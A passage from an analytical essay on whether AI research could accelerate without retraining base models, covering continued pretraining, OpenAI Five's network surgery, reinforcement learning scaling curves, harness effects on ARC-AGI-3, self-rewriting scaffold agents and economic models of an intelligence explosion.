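The most direct method is continued pretraining, in which a developer resumes the original training on new or better data. In an early example, Google made Minerva by further training its language model PaLM on 118 gigabytes of scientific text, cleaned to keep the mathematical notation intact. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that this took about 10 percent as much computation as pretraining. The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM on the two hardest of four tests, although that PaLM had 67 times as many parameters.

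A developer who wants a bigger network can grow the old one. To widen a layer, a program copies some of its units and splits each copied unit's outgoing weights between the original and the copy. The larger network then computes exactly what the smaller one did, and further training can use the added capacity. This works for changes that only add something, but usually not for a new architecture.

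### OpenAI Five

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-documented test of reusing a trained model over a long project. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a network of about 159 million parameters, to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The developers kept changing the network, its inputs and the reward, and the game's publisher kept changing the rules. Retraining from scratch each time would have been too expensive, so the developers built a set of tools they called surgery. After each change, they used these tools to convert the old weights into a new network that played equally well, or approximately so when an exact match wasn't possible, and continued training from there.

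OpenAI performed more than twenty surgeries in ten months, about one every two weeks, and many other attempts failed. One change of game version came eight days before OpenAI Five played the world champions, OG. Afterwards, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final design and settings.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019 | May 18 to June 12, 2019 |
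| Computation (petaflop/s-days) | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Surgeries | More than 20 | None |
| Result | Beat OG 2–0 | Won over 98 percent of games against the final OpenAI Five |

A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for one day. Berner and colleagues write that Rerun took two months, although the dates they give are only 25 days apart. At two months each, they calculate, twenty restarts would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40. They call this comparison naive because without surgery they would probably have made fewer changes. Even at 25 days each, twenty restarts would have taken about 16 months.

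The case for reusing a trained model is that improvements arrived every week or two, while a full training run took longer. Surgery let the agent benefit from each improvement almost at once, and the developers always had a strong agent to test the next idea on.

The results of Rerun are evidence against reusing a trained model. Rerun became a much better player than OpenAI Five with a fifth of the computation, and it was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it. OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill, and Berner and colleagues describe continuing a long run without hurting its final performance as an unsolved problem. An agent changed twenty times during training may therefore be worse than one trained with all twenty changes from the start.

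Nobody could have trained Rerun first, because its settings came from the previous ten months of work. That suggests a mixed strategy for automated AI research, in which developers reuse weights while they look for improvements and train from scratch once they have found enough. Generation times would then be long, but the AI would keep improving between generations. OpenAI Five used less than a thousandth of the computation of the largest training runs of 2024, so it is weak evidence about how well surgery would work on a frontier model.

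### Learning without forgetting

A model that keeps learning can lose old skills as it gains new ones. Research on continual learning tries to prevent this, with mixed results for language models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two open models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved Qwen's coding but did not help on every task.

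Imitation did more damage than reinforcement learning. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 40,000 worked solutions written by a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse on every task outside mathematics, and Qwen got worse on a broad range of tasks but improved on a few tests of knowledge and planning. They explain the difference with a simplified mathematical model, in which reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that solves the training problems and otherwise keeps the language model's existing preferences, whereas imitation strengthens only the strategies in the demonstrations, which suit some language models worse than others. Either method can suppress a strategy that isn't needed for the training problems but is needed for another task.

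A developer who uses a model for AI research therefore can't judge an update only by the skill it targets. A coding update that makes the model worse at designing experiments could slow the loop, and more frequent updates create more chances for such losses. Broader training data reduces the risk but takes longer to train on.

### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare post-training with pretraining, one needs a common unit. Davidson and colleagues proposed the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to raise training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. They define it in four steps:

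1. Measure the performance of a model trained with computation C.
2. Apply the technique to that model and measure its performance again.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that would reach the improved performance without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The estimates of these gains come from published results, not new experiments, and are often only lower bounds. For example, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy of a model to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, then submitted the best-rated of 100 attempts. A model with 6 billion parameters did better this way than one with 175 billion that submitted a single answer. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 26-fold.

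Davidson and colleagues also count prompts and scaffolds as post-training enhancements. These techniques from their survey involve further training:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost (share of pretraining) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% |
| Learning to use a web browser | Over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% |
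| Training a judge to choose among 100 solutions | Over 26 on maths | 0.05% |
| Practising on coding puzzles the model wrote itself | Over 22 on coding | 0.04% |
| Imitating a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% |
| Further training on cleaned scientific text (Minerva) | Over 67 on maths, about 5 on other science tests | 10% |
| Training on human demonstrations and preferences | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% |

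Most of the post-training techniques in the survey improve a model as much as pretraining it with more than five times the computation would, and they usually take less than 1 percent of the computation used in pretraining. On a fixed cluster that takes 90 days to pretrain a model, 1 percent of that computation takes less than a day, while five times as much would take 15 months.

But these gains don't amount to a new generation of model. Each applies to particular tasks, whereas more pretraining helps almost everywhere. The enormous figure for following instructions mostly reflects how badly a base model follows them. The strongest model can't improve by imitating a larger one, because there is no better model to imitate. The unit is also unreliable for large gains. When Davidson and colleagues extrapolated from the trend in PaLM's scores, Minerva's gain on one maths test came to 1.2 million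 when voting among several answers was included, which they considered implausible. They also didn't know how much the techniques could achieve together.

### Reinforcement learning on a shared base

Since 2023, reinforcement learning has made post-training more powerful and increased the computation it requires. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, or 3.75 percent of the computation used for pretraining. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Khatri and colleagues don't say whether either pair shares a base model.

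Other releases clearly improve a model that was already trained. DeepSeek built R1-Zero and its successor R1 on the base model it had already trained for V3. DeepCoder-14B, an open coding model, came from further reinforcement learning on one of DeepSeek's reasoning models, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning a Qwen model from Alibaba. Three organisations improved the same weights in turn, and only Alibaba had to pretrain them.

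There is less evidence on frontier models. Engadget reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but would use its base for further reinforcement learning. A base model can evidently remain useful after a developer gives up on the product built from it. Zvi Mowshowitz found small differences between the pretraining of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. This is also consistent with a long period in which most progress came from sources other than pretraining, but it doesn't show that any two of those models share weights.

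### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

How long developers can keep improving one base model depends partly on whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills or only makes existing ones more reliable. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The score for a single attempt shows how reliable the model is, while the score for hundreds of attempts shows what it can do at all.

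*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems when the models had only a few attempts at each one. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

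Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school maths questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with at least one valid chain of reasoning. Guessing also hardly ever works in coding, where a program has to pass a series of tests. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised at the time, stays within what the base model can already do, while imitating a stronger model can add new abilities.

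Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite from ProRL, a project at the chip company NVIDIA that ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to Khatri and colleagues, ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 chip-hours, and found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports the complaint that most studies stop after a few hundred steps, too early for new abilities to appear.

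Longer runs can also stop improving. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes one run whose coding scores suddenly collapsed and others that levelled off. The remedy was a reset that keeps the weights but clears the optimiser's memory and replaces the older copy of the model that training uses as an anchor. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, the ProRL model stagnated after about 3,000 steps. NVIDIA then raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512 and continued from the same weights. After another 394 hours on 64 chips, the maths score had risen from 61.7 to 63.7 and the coding score from 52.0 to 56.6. NVIDIA argues that such plateaus come from too little exploration and aren't a fundamental limit. The model did start improving again, but it gained only two to five points in more than two weeks of training, and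 the test covers one very small model.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) suggests that both sides were partly right. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to simplify logic circuits. Afterwards it could find valid short solutions within 16 attempts that the original model rarely found within 1,024, and it applied what it had learned to a type of simplification that training had never required. In other experiments, they varied the pretraining. Whether new strategies emerged depended on whether pretraining had organised basic skills into procedures that reinforcement learning could later compress. A base model that lacks such procedures might therefore need more pretraining before reinforcement learning can help.

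Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes in one study. The pattern that Yue and colleagues had described was the most common, especially in mathematics. But on a planning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent. Across 240 questions, the trained model used fewer distinct methods per question (an average of 2.66, compared with the base model's 3.24), but 12.7 percent of its responses used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question.

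That last figure doesn't prove that the methods were new. If the base model uses a method 5 percent of the time, a sample of 16 responses will not include it in 44 percent of cases. Even a large rise in pass@1024 can come from a rare skill becoming more common. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from 10 to 87 percent, even though the base model could already solve the problem.

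Whether a skill is new in this strict sense may not matter much for an intelligence explosion. An AI researcher that finds a good idea once in 10,000 attempts is useless unless something can check all 10,000 with few resources. If training raises that rate to one in two, the same chips do thousands of times as much useful work. How far such gains can go before they flatten is more important.

### Saturating curves

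Khatri and colleagues measured this flattening in a study that used more than 400,000 chip-hours. They trained models on about 53,000 maths problems and tracked the pass rate on 1,000 others. The results fit a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and finally levels off:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after reinforcement learning with computation C, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation that delivers half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For ScaleRL, the study's best recipe, B was about 2. At that value, twice C_mid delivers 80 percent of the gain, four times C_mid delivers 94 percent, and ten times C_mid delivers 99 percent, so further computation adds almost nothing. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of the study's longest run closely predicted the next 50,000.

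However, better software can raise the ceiling, allowing further gains from the same base model. In one experiment, calculating the network's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent, though the same fix made little difference to the finished ScaleRL recipe on that model. Larger batches and longer answers also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress.

A better base model also leaves more room for improvement through reinforcement learning. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, reached a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model used in most of the experiments, and it passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning.

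The equation describes one model, one recipe and one set of problems, so it doesn't show where a developer would stop if AI researchers kept supplying harder problems and better recipes. Cheng and colleagues also found that how well such curves predict later training depends on the training data and the skill being tested. Still, the curves are a good reason to doubt that more reinforcement learning alone can replace new base models indefinitely. Davidson and Houlden also warn that the returns to post-training might diminish strongly if the base model never changes.

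### When reinforcement learning becomes the slow step

Improving a model with reinforcement learning avoids a long delay only while the reinforcement learning itself is short. At R1-Zero's 3.75 percent of pretraining compute, it would take about three days on a cluster that needs 90 days for pretraining. Ten times as much compute would take about a month, and a hundred times as much would take 11 months. Two tenfold increases like the one from o1 to o3 would therefore make reinforcement learning by far the longer stage, unless the developer also made it more efficient.

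The length of each attempt at a task causes a separate delay that extra chips don't remove. A game of Dota 2 could take up to two hours on OpenAI's training system. If OpenAI had waited for the latest version of the agent to finish whole games, it could have updated the weights only once every two hours. Instead, it trained the network on fragments about half a minute long while the game was still in progress. This was possible because the agent earned small rewards during the game, for instance for collecting resources.

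Research projects offer fewer rewards of this kind, since an experiment may produce no results until it ends. ScaleRL lets training run at most eight steps ahead of the model that generates the attempts, because learning from outdated attempts works badly. The longest ScaleRL run had about 7,400 steps. Under this limit, a run of that length would take at least 77 days if each attempt took two hours, and at least two and a half years if each took a day.

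These times would be shorter if AI systems ran experiments faster, or if training methods needed fewer steps or could work with older data. But a developer who trains AI systems on realistic, day-long research projects could wait as long for reinforcement learning as others wait for pretraining.

### A model of saturation and resets

A small model shows when the time between new base models determines the overall pace. Suppose that a new base arrives every T months and that, before any post-training, it is b software doublings better than the previous base was. Post-training then adds up to G further doublings. After t months on the same base it has added

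G × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where τ (tau) is the time in which post-training delivers 63 percent of its potential. After three times τ it has delivered 95 percent.

Each new base makes room for another G doublings, but the developer may not be able to keep the gains from the old one. If those gains are lost, post-training improves every model by the same amount, and the long-run pace is b/T regardless of G and τ. With b = 2, G = 3, τ = 1 month and a new base every 3 months, the first model ends up 2.9 doublings above its base. The second base starts only 2 doublings above the first, so post-training takes ten days to bring the new model up to the level of the old one.

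If the new model inherits all the gains, for example by training on the old model's best work, the pace is

(b + G × (1 − e^(−T/τ))) / T

The table gives the long-run pace in doublings per month. Post-training begins at 3 doublings a month in every column, slightly faster than Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate for the start of an explosion. In the last column, post-training takes ten times as long to saturate, with G = 30 and τ = 10 months.

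| Months between new bases | Gains lost | Gains inherited, fast saturation | Gains inherited, slow saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 1.9 |

When post-training gains saturate quickly, training a new base model every 12 months instead of every 6 halves the pace of progress, because post-training adds little after the third month. When they saturate slowly, the same change reduces the pace by only about a quarter. The time between pretraining runs therefore determines the long-run pace if it is several times longer than post-training gains take to saturate, or if those gains are lost with each new base model.

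Faster research doesn't help much when a base saturates quickly. If AI researchers exhaust a base's potential ten times as quickly while new bases still arrive every three months, the pace rises by only 3 percent, to the maximum of (b + G)/T. To go faster, they have to shorten T or raise b or G. Better recipes for reinforcement learning raise G, as they did in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. An AI workforce that kept finding such recipes would turn fast saturation into slow saturation without any new base.

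## Gains that leave the weights unchanged

Some improvements need no training. A developer can let a model think for longer, put a better scaffold around it, or run it more cheaply. The weights stay the same, so AI researchers could benefit within hours or days of a discovery.

### Better answers, faster thinking and more copies

A model can produce better answers by reasoning for longer, or by attempting a problem many times and submitting the best attempt. Both use computation that could have run other AI researchers. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, and a program can check the answers. With 100 attempts, it solves that problem 63 percent of the time. If it instead made one attempt at each of 100 equally hard problems, it would solve one on average. Repeated attempts therefore don't increase the number of problems solved, but they let the developer focus on the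 problem that matters most.

Better scaffolds also improve a model's answers, for instance by letting it run its code and read the error messages. A good scaffold may need no extra computation to use, though someone has to find and test it. If it works by making the model try several times, it uses as much computation as any other search.

Some changes let a model run on less computation while giving about the same answers. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the chips move less data. Caching keeps the results of processing text the model has already read. Routing sends easy requests to a smaller model. The developer can use the freed chips to run more copies, and if the saving shortens each step of a model's thinking, every copy also thinks faster. Faster thinking helps more than extra copies do, because extra copies duplicate some of each other's work. If the same researchers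 all thought twice as fast, progress could double, as long as their experiments kept up.

These savings have limits. Suppose a small model costs a tenth as much to run as the large one and can handle 70 percent of the requests. Routing those requests to it would cut the cost of the workload by a factor of 2.7. Even if the small model were free, the factor would be only 3.3, because the large model would still handle the other 30 percent. If quantization from 16 bits to 4 gave another factor of four and caching a factor of two, the total would be about 22-fold, or 4.4 software doublings. That is slightly less than the five doublings needed to double the pace of progress once under Davidson's central estimate of N = 5. These figures are illustrative, but developers already use all three methods, so part of the gain would have been realized before an explosion began.

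### How much a harness can matter

A harness is the scaffold around a model during a test. On at least one test, the choice of harness made an enormous difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, and its score compares how efficiently an AI and people solve them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives these scores and total costs for one model in two harnesses:

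| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations so that Astra could build on earlier work. With the adapter, the best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49 percent fewer tokens. A change like this would give automated research better answers, faster thinking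 and enough spare computation to run about twice as many copies.

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. Within the Standard harness, more reasoning generally raised the score, and maximum effort also cost the least, perhaps because better plans need fewer moves. Thinking longer per move therefore doesn't always reduce the number of AI researchers that can run on the same compute. But according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores typically level off as thinking time increases.

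OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. With the official harness, the model lost its private reasoning after every move, had to work out the game again each time, and scored 13.3 percent. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, the same model scored 38.3 percent with a sixth of the output tokens.

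None of this establishes a self-sustaining loop. People designed these features, and the gain from no longer discarding a model's memory comes only once. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product Codex already used both settings, so AI researchers at OpenAI would presumably have them before an explosion began. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, which research often lacks. In another harness that let it run code, Astra wrote its own planners and search programs for each game. This is closer to self-improvement, but ARC Prize doesn't report whether the tools from one game made Astra better at building tools for the next.

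### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

Researchers have tested the loop more directly by letting an AI system edit the program around a fixed language model. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003), a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change helps. Nobody can prove this for changes to real AI systems, so later designs test each change instead.

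An early version with a language model was the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), by Zelikman and colleagues. It uses one program to write others, then updates the first program according to how well the others work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, object that success at the tasks used in such systems doesn't always reflect the skills that self-improvement requires. Their own system is a coding agent, whose task of rewriting its own code is itself a coding problem. It works like this:

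1. An archive starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files.
2. The system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
3. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent could edit individual lines instead of whole files. It also made several attempts at each problem and had a model choose the best one, so some of the gain came from using more computation per problem.

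Later designs mostly change how the system chooses or guides the next edit. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the performance of all its descendants, since an agent with a mediocre score may still have good descendants. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also let an agent compare its behaviour on different problems, or its attempt at a problem with another agent's. They tested both methods on the same open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

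The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. All scores come from subsets of the tests except the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot scores:

| System | Test | First score | Best score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% | About 2 weeks |
| Huxley | SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 93 hours |
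| Mendel | SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 78.3% | 96 hours |
| Darwin | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% | |
| Huxley | Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 44 hours |
| Mendel | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.2% | 40 hours |

The Darwin runs used older models, so the rows don't show how much better the later methods are. The Mendel experiments used a SWE-bench subset of only 60 problems, so the Mendel system's ten-point gain amounts to six problems and its lead over Huxley to three. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had the budget for only a few repeat runs.

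The loops are fast, but they take much longer than the seconds Ord estimates for a better scaffold. The Darwin run produced a new agent about every four hours. The Huxley and Mendel runs each made 24 changes, or one every two to four hours. An agent can write a change quickly, but testing it on coding problems takes time. An automated AI researcher would need longer tests, because it takes longer to find out whether it is good at research than whether it can fix a bug.

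There is some evidence of feedback, meaning that improved agents are better at improving agents. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, progress tapered off quickly, but it lasted longer when improved agents made them. The procedure for choosing which agent to change stayed fixed, however. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents go further by making the modification procedure editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while it works on a problem, so it doesn't need a separate round of evolution.

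No published run has lasted long enough to show where the gains stop. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether more rounds would have helped, and they describe their system as inherently limited by its underlying model. The Mendel system scored near the maximum on Polyglot, so that test can't measure much further progress. An agent can also keep improving on the test it evolved on while gaining little elsewhere. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, Mendel's best Polyglot scaffold raised the score only from 16.7 to 26.7 percent, and the Huxley scaffold lowered it to 13.3 percent.

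### Fast but soon exhausted, or fast enough

Ord doubts how far these loops can go because scaffolds play a small part in making an AI good at AI research. He thinks a fixed model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold might improve somewhat, but is "very unlikely to take off towards infinity". He argues this from the structure of AI development and doesn't test it.

Davidson, however, writes in the Forethought note on retraining that better runtime efficiency and other post-training enhancements "could potentially allow very fast takeoff without needing to retrain from scratch". He doesn't estimate how large these gains could be. His spreadsheet without retraining gives an idea of how fast such a takeoff could be, but it assumes that such discoveries never run out, which Ord denies.

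The theory behind the Mendel system fits Ord's view. Liu and colleagues represent a scaffold as a finite list of design choices, each right or wrong. A better method corrects the wrong choices sooner, but progress ends when all of them are right. In real scaffolds the list isn't fixed, since an agent can always add a new tool. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) offers a more general argument that one program with access to the same fixed resources could simulate every later version of a self-rewriting agent. Rewriting therefore doesn't extend what such an agent can compute in principle. The argument doesn't address speed, and it no longer applies if the environment keeps supplying new information, such as experimental results.

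Unlike many gains from post-training, scaffold gains can carry over to a new base model. The best agent from the Darwin run evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19.0 percent and the evolved one scored 59.5 percent. The Mendel scaffold similarly raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45 to 75 percent. A developer can therefore keep the old scaffold when switching to a new base model and improve it further. Even if scaffold gains run out between pretraining runs, they can add to the progress from one generation to the next.

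### Two conditions for an explosion

Whether Ord or Davidson is right also depends on what kind of improvement AI research needs. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli models research as a large set of tasks that all contribute to progress. AI can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computation performs on those tasks. Doing a task better counts as a gain in efficiency, because he treats improving quality and using less computation as interchangeable within a task.

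Tadepalli designed the model to avoid an odd implication of the usual growth equation. In that equation, only the total amount of research labour matters, so enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. In his model, extra copies help only with tasks that the AI can already do.

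The tasks left to people set a ceiling. If people must do a share m of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can't raise research above

L / m^(1/(1−σ))

where L is what the human researchers could do without AI. The letter σ (sigma) measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. At zero it can't do so at all, and Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. The table, worked out from his formulas with that value, gives total research output as a multiple of L:

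| AI labour (human staff = 1) | People must do 50% of tasks | People must do 10% | People must do 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 | 134,000 |

Making AI more efficient to run moves a developer down a column of the table, and making it more capable moves the developer to the right. Neither improvement can replace the other for long. When people must do half the tasks, increasing AI labour from 10 to 1,000 raises research by only about a third, because everything else has to wait for the human work. With AI labour at 10, reducing the human share from 10 percent to 1 percent adds nothing, because the same chips have to cover more tasks.

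An explosion therefore requires each doubling of cumulative research to more than double both the AI labour that the chips supply (the efficiency returns) and the ceiling set by the human tasks (the capability returns). In the long run, whether progress accelerates depends on the lower of the two returns.

### What the estimates say

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff at leading AI companies. His main measure of efficiency is the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. By this measure, efficiency rises about 3.2-fold a year. He gives it half the weight and divides the rest among three estimates based on training. Staff numbers grow about 2.4-fold a year.

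He estimates the capability returns from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. From the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work left to people. By this calculation, doubling cumulative research cuts the human share of tasks by a factor of 2.5 and raises the ceiling about elevenfold.

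| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of random draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 draws of the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli stresses that 49 percent isn't the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and the data are noisy. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because its returns are lower in 80 percent of draws. The result depends most on the pace of efficiency progress. No draw in the slowest fifth produces an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth. Estimates of this pace vary greatly among his sources. The past training gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale amount to only 9 percent a year.

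These estimates give Davidson some support. If efficiency is the bottleneck, an explosion most needs models that take less compute to run, and some of that reduction requires no training. But runtime reductions alone let more AI researchers run without widening what they can do, so they could sustain an explosion only if something else kept reducing the human share of the work. Better scaffolds and longer reasoning might do that for a while, since a model with good tools can do tasks it would otherwise fail.

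If AI can do every research task, progress no longer has to wait for human work, and only the efficiency condition remains in Tadepalli's equations. Improvements in running efficiency could then sustain an explosion by themselves, if the efficiency returns stayed above 1. However, Tadepalli considers his model unsuited to this case. It represents AI that surpasses the best human researchers only as more efficient, so it can't represent an explosion driven by much better judgment about what to study. The equations also leave out, once AI can do every task, the possibility that a thousand copies of one AI researcher share the same blind spots.

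The estimates are also weak evidence about progress without new training, because both compare successive models. The fall in the cost of a fixed score includes gains from newly trained models that do the same work with less computation, and time horizons have grown largely because companies released better models. At Tadepalli's central estimates, an explosion with no new training would require at least 93 percent of efficiency progress and at least 29 percent of software-driven progress in capability to come from changes to an existing model. The 29 percent seems possible, given how much scaffolds have raised some scores, but the 93 percent seems implausible, since quantization, caching and routing have limits and much of the past progress came from better training. If only half of efficiency progress came without new training, the efficiency returns would fall to about 0.5 and progress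 would slow.

His model can't show how much retraining would delay an explosion that does rely on new AI models. It counts only the computation that runs AI researchers, leaving out training and experiments. The equations omit training time, so each improvement takes effect immediately, and his 49 percent would be the same whether a training run took a day or a year.

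## How takeoff forecasts account for training time

Tadepalli's equations leave out training time, and so do some forecasts of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating research to far surpassing human researchers. Forecasters make different assumptions about how the discovery of an improvement leads to a better AI researcher. Some assume the improvement takes effect at once, and some assume it takes effect gradually through further training. Others estimate how long people would need to make the same progress, then divide that time by how much AI speeds up research.

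### Improvements that take effect at once

The main simulation by Davidson and Houlden doesn't separate gains in pretraining from gains in post-training, so a better pretraining method speeds up research as soon as a better prompt does. Only their variant with retraining accounts for the difference at all.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of model to the whole economy. Progress in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

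As Ord describes their model, the amount of AI labour is the available computing power times the AI's efficiency, so any gain in efficiency immediately supplies more AI researchers. That is realistic for a method that lets an existing AI model run on less computing power, but too fast for one that requires training a new AI model. However, Ord points out that their model also leaves out gains in intelligence, which would make progress faster.

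A three-month training run would hardly matter at the start of a six-year process but would matter a great deal near the end, when doublings in the model take days. With any fixed delay, the singularity would never arrive. Because this explosion also depends on hardware, delays other than training may be longer. A chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, according to figures in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy.

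### A threshold without a date

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in human labour or computing power. In their model, an AI system's capability depends on the product of training efficiency and training compute. The equations have no term for the length of a training run, so better algorithms raise capability as soon as someone finds them.

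The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities and requires the product to exceed 1:

- how much training efficiency rises when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI capability rises
- how much capability rises when training efficiency rises

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They set the first quantity to 1 because training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate from Epoch AI's data that doubling effective training compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. Those 4.5 points must then at least double research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

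The actual productivity gain per point seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive when its models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. That is 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure it is based on very likely too high. At 9 percent, doubling training efficiency raises research effort by only about 48 percent, so the loop has a little over half the strength it needs, though Cunningham and colleagues expect the loop to get stronger.

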